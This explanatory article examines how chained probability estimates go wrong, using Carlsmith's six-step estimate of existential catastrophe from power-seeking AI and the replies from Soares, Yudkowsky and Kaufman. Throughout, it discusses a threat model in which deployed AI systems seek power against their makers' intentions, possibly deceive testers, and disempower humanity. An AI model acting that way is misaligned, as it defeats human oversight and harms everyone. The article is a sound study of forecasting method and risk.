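# Checking multi-step probability estimates against the opposite outcome, with AI risk as the test case

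## Multi-step probability estimates and how they go wrong

A multi-step probability estimate splits an uncertain outcome into a series of smaller events, called steps, that lead up to it, gives each step a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to produce a chain estimate. Forecasters use this method for questions that are hard to judge all at once, such as whether a candidate will win a party's nomination or whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. A direct estimate, by contrast, is a single overall probability given without multiplying. Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a few percent to near certainty, and some of the low ones are chain estimates. People dispute whether those figures are low because the risk is low or because of how forecasters chose and scored the steps.

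### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. Mathematicians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A. The multiplication rule in LibreTexts' *The Addition and Multiplication Rules of Probability* links it to the probability that both events happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Applying the rule again for each further event gives the chain rule:

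P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Each factor is the probability of a step given that every earlier step has happened. Suppose a traveller needs four trains in a row, and each runs on 80% of days. Multiplying the four 80% chances gives a 41% chance of completing the journey, which is right only if the trains fail independently. But suppose it snows on one day in five, and each train has a 20% chance of running in snow and a 95% chance on a clear day. Each train still runs on 80% of days, but the first train running makes snow less likely, so the second train's chance rises to 91%. Given that all the earlier trains have run, the third train's chance is 94% and the fourth's is 95%. The chance of completing the journey is then 65%.

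Snow is a common cause in this example, a background fact that makes several steps likely or unlikely together. When the common cause is strong, the correct probabilities for late steps, given the earlier ones, can be very near 100% even though each step looked doubtful at the outset.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains a chain estimate that has drawn much criticism of this kind. Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against their makers' intentions. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.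 Each probability in his argument is conditional on the earlier steps.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
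| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the product the most. With both set to 100%, it would be 32%. One is the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith expected full control over an AI's objectives to be very hard, but he was much less sure that dangerous systems would still look attractive to deploy. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems, and he thought successful deception by an AI was a fairly specific behaviour. The other step is the growth of power-seeking, where he pointed to the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane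 Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone.

Carlsmith was not confident in his 5.1% estimate. Using low-end and high-end numbers for every step gave him a range from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Multi-step estimates can vary this much because small shifts in the same direction compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

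### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" after the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver had assumed "a 50 percent chance of surviving each subsequent stage", as quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the fallacy roughly as listing several stages that must happen on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The problem is that anybody can do this to almost any proposition, including ones that turned out to be true. Yudkowsky traces the small numbers to several distinct errors.

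The first mistake on Yudkowsky's list is failing to condition on the earlier steps. The forecaster judges a late step as it looks today, rather than as it would look in a world where all the earlier steps had come true. In Yudkowsky's view, knowing the chain rule is no sure protection, because people who merely imagine a surprising event revise their picture of the world much less than people who watch it happen. He offered this explanation as a guess and cited no experiment for it, but the difficulty is easy to see in Carlsmith's chain. By the fifth step, safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, companies have deployed dangerous ones anyway, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. Carlsmith thought that severe accidents would tend to bring recalls, regulation and perhaps worldwide bans, which makes the fifth step less likely. But such accidents would also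 mean that earlier warnings had not been enough, which makes it more likely. Conditioning can therefore raise or lower an estimate, and neglecting it makes the product too low only when the steps tend to come true together.

Another error is avoiding probabilities near 100%, which lowers the final estimate further with each added step. If an outcome has a true probability of 80% and is split into twelve equally likely steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 98%. A forecaster who thinks it immodest to go above 90% on anything will report 28%. Arbital adds that the danger is greatest for readers who know the research on overconfidence, because it has taught them to distrust a string of 98% judgements. A sceptic who wants a low estimate can also exploit this error by listing more steps.

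The same error can also produce high estimates of catastrophe. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives the example of humanity surviving the next hundred years of superintelligent AI, which requires surviving each year in turn. Somebody who knows little about any particular year might give each one a 99% chance of survival, and would arrive at a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The forecaster avoids extreme numbers here too, but the steps now lead to survival, so survival ends up looking improbable.

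Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters treat optional steps as required. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines *conjunctive* models as those in which a disaster needs several conditions at once. The disaster can then be no more probable than any one of the conditions. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as each of them. Multiplying probabilities suits the conjunctive case, but treating a disjunctive risk as conjunctive leaves out every route to the outcome that skips a step.

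The product of the steps' probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of the outcome if every step is necessary, and a lower bound if the steps together guarantee the outcome. Carlsmith's six steps together guarantee the outcome, but it could also happen without some of them. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy them by accident, and systems that fall short of his definition might still seek power. Carlsmith acknowledged these routes, called his figure a lower bound, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them.

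Harms makes all three charges against a more recent chain. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that no alarming near miss leads humanity to shut them down, and an 80% chance that they could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Harms objects that the list leaves out gradual loss of control to AI systems and the deliberate use of a well-behaved AI by malicious people. The blogger had considered malicious use and put it at 8%, about three times that product. He meant the 2.6% to cover only misaligned AI, so leaving out malicious use was not an arithmetic mistake, but it is a good reason not to quote 2.6% as the total risk from AI.

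Carlsmith knew of this criticism when he published his estimate, and he listed three worries about his method. He might have failed to imagine what he would believe after learning that the earlier steps were true, and so treated the steps as less connected than they are. His result might depend on how many steps he listed, because people are generally reluctant to assign very high probabilities. And the conclusion might be true even if some of the steps were false. He granted this last point. To address the other two, he restated the argument with fewer steps and in terms of humanity being fine, but he did not claim that this removed the biases.

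### Why multiplying is still defensible

Yudkowsky concluded from his list that this way of reasoning is "a doomed methodology", and wrote that he had never used it himself. The list does not support quite so sweeping a conclusion. The chain rule is a theorem, so when every factor is a correct conditional probability, the product is exactly the probability that all the steps happen, however many there are. Forecasters who fail to condition each step on the earlier ones, or who avoid probabilities as high as 98%, get the inputs wrong. Those who treat optional steps as required misread the output. A forecaster can correct any of these errors and still multiply.

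Jeff Kaufman (2016) wrote the most direct defence, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, after Yudkowsky held up one of his posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman answered that his numbers had been conditional all along, as a footnote said, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none with a meaningful chance of success. He also had no motive to make the number small, because he wanted cryonics to work and had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He conceded that it is very hard to reason as if several surprising steps had already happened. He also conceded that an early version of his model had so many categories of miscellaneous failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons",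 an example of the drift toward middling numbers.

Kaufman argues that people have little to go on when they guess at something large and uncertain, and that listing the steps makes them think each one through. He expects this to help against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much a project will demand. He points to conversion funnels, in which a business predicts sales by multiplying the share of visitors who click, the share of those who fill in a form, and so on. He reports that these do much better than a guess at the overall rate, though he gives no figures. But the success of funnels with measured rates is little evidence that multiplication works on rates somebody has had to imagine. A business can count thousands of visitors at every stage, whereas nobody has a count of the times that power-seeking AI did or did not escape correction.

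Kaufman makes a stronger point when he notes that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of the method failing, one of them Kaufman's own disputed post, and that judging whether the method helps or hurts in general would take many more. Showing that chain estimates usually come out too low requires a track record of such estimates, not just a list of possible errors.

Direct estimates can also mislead, because, as Carlsmith observed, using very few steps or forecasting the conclusion outright can hide how many things have to happen. If somebody gives his six-step scenario a 30% probability overall and accepts his figures for the first two steps, the other four must average about 87%. That view may be defensible, but a person can give the 30% estimate without noticing what it implies about the other steps. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more probable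 than one of its parts. Bentham's Bulldog cited this fallacy in defence of his 2.6% estimate, and Harms, who criticises that figure, agrees that "reasoning in stages is sometimes good". As Carlsmith put it, bias in one way of estimating does not show that another way is better.

Chain estimates and direct estimates can both mislead, so forecasters have come up with three ways to test one estimate against another. First, a forecaster can estimate the opposite outcome through its own chain of steps, as Nate Soares of MIRI did for humanity's survival, and see whether the two results add up to 100%, as the complement rule requires (Bloom 2019, *Probability Notes*). Second, the forecaster can compare a direct estimate with the product of the steps and look for the step that accounts for any gap. Third, the forecaster can merge, split or reorder the steps, which should not change the estimate because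 the probability of the whole scenario stays the same.

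## Estimating survival as a separate chain of steps

To check a probability of catastrophe against the probability of survival, a forecaster needs a second estimate that could have differed from the first. A forecaster could restate the same steps in the opposite sense, but this mirror-image version often cannot give a different answer. Another option is a survival chain, a new list of things that must all go right for humanity. Its estimate usually does differ from the original, and the implications of the difference depend on whether the steps in each list are necessary, sufficient or neither.

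### The mirror-image version

In the appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith reverses his six steps to estimate the chance of survival. The original gives a 65% chance that building dangerous systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070, so the reversed version starts with a 35% chance that it does not. Each later step assumes that no earlier one has already prevented catastrophe. The 20% chance of weak incentives to build the systems therefore applies only to the 65% of futures in which people can build them, and it adds 13 percentage points to the total chance of survival.

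| How humanity avoids the catastrophe by 2070 | Probability, if no earlier way has worked | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems does not become possible and affordable | 35% | 35.0 |
| There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 |
| Safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 60% | 31.2 |
| Deployed systems do not seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 35% | 7.3 |
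| The power-seeking does not grow until it disempowers nearly everyone | 60% | 8.1 |
| The loss of power is not an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 |
| Total | | 94.9 |

The original chain gave 5.1%, so the two estimates add up to 100%. But every number in the middle column is 100% minus the number in the original, and that alone makes the totals agree. If the original probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the total for the mirror image is always

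1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

This holds for any numbers, even unreasonable ones. A forecaster who gave all six steps 50% would get 1.6% for catastrophe and 98.4% for survival, and one who gave them all 99% would get 94.1% and 5.9%.

The survival chain can reveal a problem only if the forecaster answers its questions afresh. Some people think it prudent to put a low probability on any claim, however it is framed, and Carlsmith wrote the positive version mainly to counter that habit. Suppose someone with this habit gives a 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and a week later gives a 40% chance that they are not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 80%. The error is much smaller in the final totals. Catastrophe stays at 5.1% and survival comes to 92.3%, for a sum of 97.4%, which most people would put down to rounding. Comparing the answers step by step is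 therefore better than comparing the totals.

Even a careful comparison only catches inconsistent answers to the same question. Both versions have the same six steps, so if Carlsmith missed a route to catastrophe, or a common cause that affects several steps, both would contain the mistake.

### Which side gets the chain

Soares objected to the positive version on these grounds in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so it is avoided if any one of them fails. The steps to catastrophe therefore form a chain, while the ways to avoid it form a list of alternatives. Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give opposite answers to the two formats. If they answer around 50% for each of n items, a chain gives the outcome a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, while a list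 of alternatives gives it about (2ⁿ − 1) in 2ⁿ, because the outcome fails only if every alternative fails.

| Number of entries, each at 50% | Result if all must happen | Result if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The forecaster in this table knows nothing about any of the entries, yet the estimated risk ranges from near zero to near certainty. It is 12.5% with three steps towards catastrophe and 87.5% with three steps towards survival. Soares suspected that Carlsmith got his result largely because he wrote catastrophe as the chain of steps and survival as the list of alternatives.

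Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages to the nomination. After Trump had passed four, those estimates implied a 25% chance that he would be nominated, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, as Yudkowsky reported in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Market prices are also estimates, and this is a single nomination. Still, Silver's 50% estimates for the last two stages were supposed to assume success in the first four, and they looked much too low once Trump had passed those stages.

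Soares thought that shortening a chain, or adding its mirror image, would not remove the problem, and he proposed writing survival as a chain as well. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment (building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. He suggested that someone trying to be properly uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

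Soares said explicitly that these were not his numbers. He was showing what a chain for survival looks like, so the 22.5% is nobody's forecast, and it supports conclusions only about method. It works well as an example because none of the three answers looks extreme on its own. Someone could give all three, and then all six of Carlsmith's, without noticing any conflict.

### What two products can mean together

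Carlsmith's 5.1% and the illustrative 22.5% add up to 27.6%, which leaves 72.4% unassigned. At least one of the two estimates is therefore inaccurate.

A small part of the gap might come from the wording. Carlsmith's catastrophe is a permanent loss of power to AI, whereas Soares's survival means reaching 2070 alive. A world where people live on without power counts as both, which would push the total above 100%. The total could fall below 100% if something other than AI kills everyone, since that counts as neither, but this would have to be implausibly likely to explain the 72.4% gap.

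Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only a bound on the probability of the outcome, unless the steps are both necessary and jointly sufficient. If the steps together guarantee survival, humanity may also survive when a step fails, so survival is at least as probable as the product. If every step is necessary, humanity may still not survive even when they all happen, so survival is at most as probable as the product.

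The three probabilities in the illustration multiply to 22.5%. If all three steps are necessary, survival is at most 22.5% likely and catastrophe at least 77.5%. If they are only sufficient, survival is at least 22.5% likely and catastrophe at most 77.5%. By the same reasoning, the risk in Carlsmith's chain is at least 5.1% if his steps are sufficient and at most 5.1% if they are necessary. Each chain's steps can be necessary or sufficient, so combining the two chains gives four cases.

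| Steps to catastrophe (5.1%) | Steps to survival (22.5%) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Sufficient | Between 5.1% and 77.5% |
| Sufficient | Necessary | At least 77.5% |
| Necessary | Sufficient | At most 5.1% |
| Necessary | Necessary | Impossible: at most 5.1% and at least 77.5% |

If both lists are sufficient, the unassigned 72.4% is the distance between the two bounds and covers futures that neither list describes. In that case, the two products can add up to any total up to 100%. The numbers contradict each other only if both lists are necessary, because the products must then add up to at least 100%. A total of 27.6% therefore does not by itself show that any of the nine probabilities is wrong.

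It is easy to misjudge whether a step is necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a contest at the party convention. According to Arbital, Trump had already won enough delegates in the fifth stage, so the contest never took place. Without that stage, Silver's 50% estimates for the other five would have given 3.1% instead of 1.6%. The change is small, and Yudkowsky did not think neglected alternatives played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but even on Silver's own numbers, 1.6% was not an upper bound on Trump's chances.

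Soares presented his three steps as necessary for survival ("we need all three"), while Carlsmith described his six as sufficient for catastrophe. On those readings, both estimates give lower bounds on the risk, 77.5% from Soares and 5.1% from Carlsmith. The two bounds are consistent, and the lower one would simply be useless. But Carlsmith did not regard 5.1% as a loose bound, since he thought other routes added only a percentage point or two. Someone who puts the total at about 7% has to deny that humanity needs all three survival steps.

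### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith denied this in a reply that appears alongside Soares's comments. He wrote that the result depends mainly on the probability that survival needs all three things, and that this probability clearly should not be 100%. Humanity has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

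His own first step gives another example, a 35% chance that building the dangerous systems would not be possible and affordable by 2070. In that case humanity could reach 2070 with a careless research culture and a very hard alignment problem, barring some other disaster. Anyone who accepts the 35% cannot also hold that survival is at most 22.5%. Soares gave the same outcome only about a 15% chance, which is consistent with that limit. So the dispute over this example is about how fast AI will progress, which neither chain helps to answer.

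Carlsmith also found it unclear what a "probability that you need all three" would mean. It might be the probability that, without the three things, his estimate of doom should be close to 100%. He disliked putting probabilities on his own probabilities, and suggested asking what he would come to believe after some further thought.

A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by asking how likely survival is when the steps hold and how likely it is when they do not. The two cases cover every possible future, so

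P(survival) = P(all hold) × P(survival | all hold) + P(some fail) × P(survival | some fail)

Suppose survival is certain if all three steps hold and has a 50% chance if at least one fails. The probability of survival is then 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or 61.25%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 38.75%. The 50% is also invented, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that all three steps are necessary for survival.

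| Chance of survival if at least one step fails | Overall chance of survival | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all three steps are necessary) | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| 50% | 61.25% | 38.75% |
| 75% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| 93.4% | 94.9% | 5.1% |

Someone could accept both the illustrative 22.5% and Carlsmith's 5.1%, but only by believing that humanity has about a 93% chance of surviving even when at least one of the three things is missing. Adding two percentage points to the 5.1% for Carlsmith's other routes lowers this only to 91%. That is a strong claim about a world with too little time, a hard problem or careless researchers, and a reader of the six-step chain would not see that it follows.

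A single figure for "at least one step fails" is hard to judge because those futures vary widely. If the three steps are independent, exactly one fails in 45% of futures, two fail in 27.5%, and all three fail in 5%. The most common kind of failure, in which the problem is easy and the researchers are competent but they have less than 20 years, has a probability of 22.5%, the same as all three steps succeeding. If humanity's chance of survival is 75% when one step fails, 25% when two fail, and zero when all three fail, its overall chance of survival is 63.1%.

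These answers treat the three steps as interchangeable, but Soares would not. In his own estimate, most of humanity's chance came from having more time than he expects. If too little time is fatal by itself, and the other answers stay the same, the probability of survival drops to 40.6%. The disagreement is now about whether a competent field could solve an easy problem in a hurry, rather than about the format of the estimate.

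Carlsmith thought that only some outcomes need many separate things to happen. His example was the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will hit you while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. It would be wrong to defend that prediction by objecting to multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Soares agreed that outcomes differ in this way, but thought survival was one that needs many things at once. Settling their disagreement requires estimating how often humanity would survive with a step missing. The wording can't settle it, because a forecaster can write almost any outcome as either a chain or a list of alternatives.

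### The same bias in reverse

Every error that can make a catastrophe chain's estimate too low can do the same to a survival chain's, which makes the risk look too high. For a commercial flight to land safely, the engines must keep running, the controls must respond, the crew must stay alert, and so on. Somebody who lists fifty such requirements and cautiously gives each a 99% chance will conclude that the flight has a 40% chance of crashing. If the true figure is one in a million, each of fifty equally reliable requirements needs a probability of about 99.999998%. Nobody would produce that number by thinking about what feels reasonable. Harms's calculation for a century of superintelligent AI, which uses a 99% chance of survival each year, has the same fault.

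Soares met this objection when he wrote a much longer list of his own, with about fifteen entries, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Soares put the chance that it ruins humanity within our lifetimes at over 90%. On his list, a strategy for using AGI safely has to exist, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the team must not split up or leak the technology. If each of fifteen entries has an 80% chance, the probabilities multiply to 3.5%.

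Soares did not multiply the entries together, and gave no probability for any single one. He imagined a reader accusing him of "the dual fallacy" and conceded most of the point. The entries are correlated, he wrote, because a civilisation able to solve one of these problems could probably solve others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product. Some entries also trade off against each other. A sufficiently good technical solution might make careful teams or global coordination unnecessary, so not every entry is a necessary step. And humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for example by learning to emulate human brains on computers before it builds AGI.

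His main answer was that competence is a common cause. He argued that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is partly right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves highly competent. If it does, each of fifteen entries has a 98% chance of going right, and if it does not, each has a 70% chance. Averaged over both cases, each entry has a 72.8% chance, and multiplying fifteen of those together gives 0.9%. The correct answer is 7.8%, almost all of it from the case in which humanity is highly competent.

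That is nearly nine times the naive product, but it is still below 10%. Doubling the list to thirty entries of the same kind lowers the correct answer to 5.5%. The floor Soares described holds only if competence makes every entry close to certain. It also depends on a judgement about competence that the list doesn't support. Soares supported that judgement separately, chiefly with the American government's response to COVID-19, and said the one thing that would undo his whole argument was humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI. A reader who is more hopeful about humanity's competence can accept every entry on the list and still reject the 90%.

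### Adding up many routes

Writing an outcome as a list of alternatives invites a different mistake, which is adding the probabilities of alternatives that overlap. Suppose somebody lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 15% chance. Adding them gives 150%, which is impossible. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 80.3%. If they all come from a single cause, so that either all happen or none does, it is 15%. Addition is correct only when no two of the ways can happen together. Otherwise it counts some futures more than once, and every new entry raises the total even when it describes a future already on the list.

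To avoid counting twice, a forecaster can estimate each route assuming the earlier ones have not happened, as the mirror-image version does. In the example with a single cause, the first route would keep its 15% and the other nine would get 0%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne follow this procedure in *AI Survival Stories* for four ways humanity could survive.

Conditioning does not correct a habit of giving middling answers. If an outcome can happen in four ways, and each is given a 50% chance conditional on the earlier ones failing, the total is still 94%. With six ways it is 98.4%. This error can favour either side, since an optimist who lists several independent-sounding ways to survive and a pessimist who lists several ways to fail can both approach certainty without giving any single way an extreme probability. Calling the risk from AI disjunctive therefore does not settle how large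 it is. That depends on the probability of each way and how much the ways overlap.

### Rescaling the two products

A forecaster whose two chains give 5.1% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival can make the estimates add to 100% by dividing each by their sum, 27.6%. This gives an 18.6% risk of catastrophe and an 81.4% chance of survival. It is correct only if the unassigned 72.4% splits between the two outcomes in the same proportion, which means that each chain covers the same share of its outcome, 27.6% of all catastrophes and 27.6% of all survivals.

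Carlsmith did not believe this. If other routes add one or two percentage points to his 5.1%, his chain captures between about 72% and 84% of the catastrophes he was estimating. Soares's reading also rules out the rescaled figure, because it treats the three survival steps as necessary, which puts the risk at 77.5% or more. Splitting the unassigned probability equally between the two outcomes would give a 41.3% risk, but that rule is no better justified than rescaling.

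Rescaling also keeps the bias that the second chain was meant to expose, because the answer still depends on how many steps the forecaster lists. Adding a fourth survival step at 50% cuts the survival product to 11.25% and raises the rescaled risk from 18.6% to 31.4%.

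## Regrouping and reordering the steps

A survival chain tests an estimate by changing the outcome. A forecaster can also keep the outcome fixed and merge, split or reorder the steps. If the new list still describes the same futures, a coherent forecaster gets the same product, so a different product means there is a mistake somewhere.

### Why the product stays the same

Carlsmith gave 65% to his fourth step, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking systems, and 40% to his fifth, the disempowerment of nearly everyone. The multiplication rule turns the two into a single step with a 26% chance, and splitting a step runs the same calculation backwards. Order makes no difference either, because

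P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Reordering the steps can make the separate estimates completely different without changing their product. Carlsmith allowed up to two percentage points for routes to catastrophe outside his six steps. He could therefore have started with a 7.1% chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, then given a 72% chance that, if it does, all six steps will have come true. The product is still 5.1%, though neither question is in his original list.

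A forecaster who says 50% to everything does not get this stability, because the product then depends only on the number of steps.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put the check in formal terms in order to grade forecasts by AI language models before anyone knows the outcomes. For three steps P, Q and R, the forecaster's separate answers should satisfy

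P(P) × P(Q | P) × P(R | P and Q) = P(P and Q and R)

They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives Carlsmith's two steps 65% and 40% but gives 20% to both happening, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader charges the forecaster 26 cents for a bet that pays 40 cents if the first step happens, with the agreement that the 40 cents will then buy a $1 bet on the second. The forecaster has paid 26 cents for a bet that pays $1 if both steps happen. The trader buys the same bet back for 20 cents. The two bets cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps 6 cents.

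The guaranteed profit shows that the three numbers conflict, but any of them could be wrong. Raising the 20% to 26% removes the conflict, and so does lowering the 40% to 31% or the 65% to 50%. Small conflicts are normal. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model is still useful if it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They therefore count a violation only when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01 on their scale, about the profit available from someone who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

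### Carlsmith's argument in three steps

The appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains a three-step version of the argument. Carlsmith estimates a 65% chance that building the dangerous systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070. Given that, he estimates a 35% chance that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. Given both, he estimates a 20% chance that deployed systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, compared with 5.14% for the six-step version, and Carlsmith reported both as about 5%.

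Whenever all six steps come true, the three steps do too. The reverse does not hold, because the shorter list does not require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. The three-step scenario must therefore be at least as probable as the six-step one, but it comes out 0.59 percentage points less probable with Carlsmith's numbers.

One number that looks inconsistent turns out to be fine. The difficulty of building safe systems gets 35% in the short version and 40% in the long one. Carlsmith explained that the 40% assumes strong incentives to build the systems and the 35% does not, and that without such incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. He gave strong incentives an 80% chance, so his figures imply that the probability without them is 15%:

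0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 15% = 35%

The two lists agree up to this point. The short version gives a 22.75% chance that the systems are feasible and that safe ones are much harder to build, and the long version gives 20.8% for both of these plus strong incentives. They conflict on what follows, where the long version's last three steps multiply to 24.7% and the short version uses 20% instead. Even if catastrophe never happened without strong incentives, the short version would need at least 22.6% for this step to match the long version's total of 5.14%. Comparing the lists at the points where they meet can therefore help a forecaster narrow down where an error is, but it can't show whether 20% is too low or 24.7% is too high.

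The answer makes little difference. Carlsmith gave every probability as a multiple of five percentage points, and changing the 35% to 37% and the 20% to 21.4% would remove the conflict. On the scale that Paleka and colleagues use, the conflict is about 0.0002, roughly a fiftieth of their threshold.

Soares ran the same test on his own estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He first gave the three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He suspected that a longer list would lower his answer, and when he gave the six steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, the result was about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and thought his real estimate was higher than either figure.

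This gap is larger than Carlsmith's, but it doesn't prove an inconsistency by itself, because the longer list has more requirements and so can have a lower probability. The individual answers do conflict. Soares was certain of strong incentives, which makes the question about the difficulty of safe systems the same in both lists, yet he answered 95% in one and 90% in the other. He said that he chose the six numbers off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, which could explain nearly all of the discrepancy. With 92.5% for that question in both lists, and 97.5% each for the steps on damage and disempowerment, both products come to about 75%.

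### Steps that share a cause

Merging and splitting rearrange the steps a forecaster already has. A more useful regrouping starts with whatever makes several steps likely or unlikely together.

Suppose a scenario has three steps, and the forecaster does not know which of two kinds of world this is. In half of the possible worlds, each step has an 80% chance, independently of the others. In the other half, each has a 20% chance. Every step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct calculation takes each kind of world separately:

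0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 26%

The step-by-step method also gives 26% if the forecaster conditions each step on the earlier ones. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the chance that this is the favourable kind of world rises from 50% to 80%, so the second step has a 68% chance. If that happens too, the chance of the favourable world rises to 94%, so the third step has a 76.5% chance. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76.5% gives 26%.

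| Number of steps | Multiplying 50% each time | Correct probability | Correct chance of the last step, given the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 76.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13.1% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% |

With ten steps, the naive product is too low by a factor of 55. The correct figure also falls with each row, because each row describes a more demanding scenario. Soares wrote that probabilities for late steps should become so extreme that nobody could lower the total by splitting the claim further. That is true of splitting, since an 80% step cut into two equal parts becomes two steps at about 89%. But it does not hold for adding a new requirement, which should lower the total unless the earlier steps already make that requirement certain.

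The same problem arises with real data in courts and hospitals. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a pediatrician who estimated the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, by squaring the chance of a single death, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths appear to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or environment. If a first death raised the risk of a second to a hypothetical 1 in 100, the chance of two would be about 1 in 850,000.

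The common cause is harder to see in imagined futures. A reader replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum found one in Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which had about thirty events and gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. The reader argued that if they did go well, one plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Somebody would then probably also be working on revival, and nine of the ten remaining ways to fail would become less likely.

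A common cause can also push two steps in opposite directions, making the naive product too high. If one step has an 80% chance and the other 20% in half of the possible worlds, and the reverse is true in the other half, each step has a 50% chance overall. The naive product is then 25%, but both steps happen in only 16% of cases.

### What Carlsmith and Soares thought the common causes were

Soares argued that if one or two surprising steps on a list have already happened, some underlying force probably favours the rest. Carlsmith agreed, and said in his replies that a good formulation of an argument makes such a force an explicit step. For example, if Trump's nomination depended mostly on his skill as a campaigner, the forecaster should estimate how likely he is to be a good campaigner, and leave some probability that he wins without being one.

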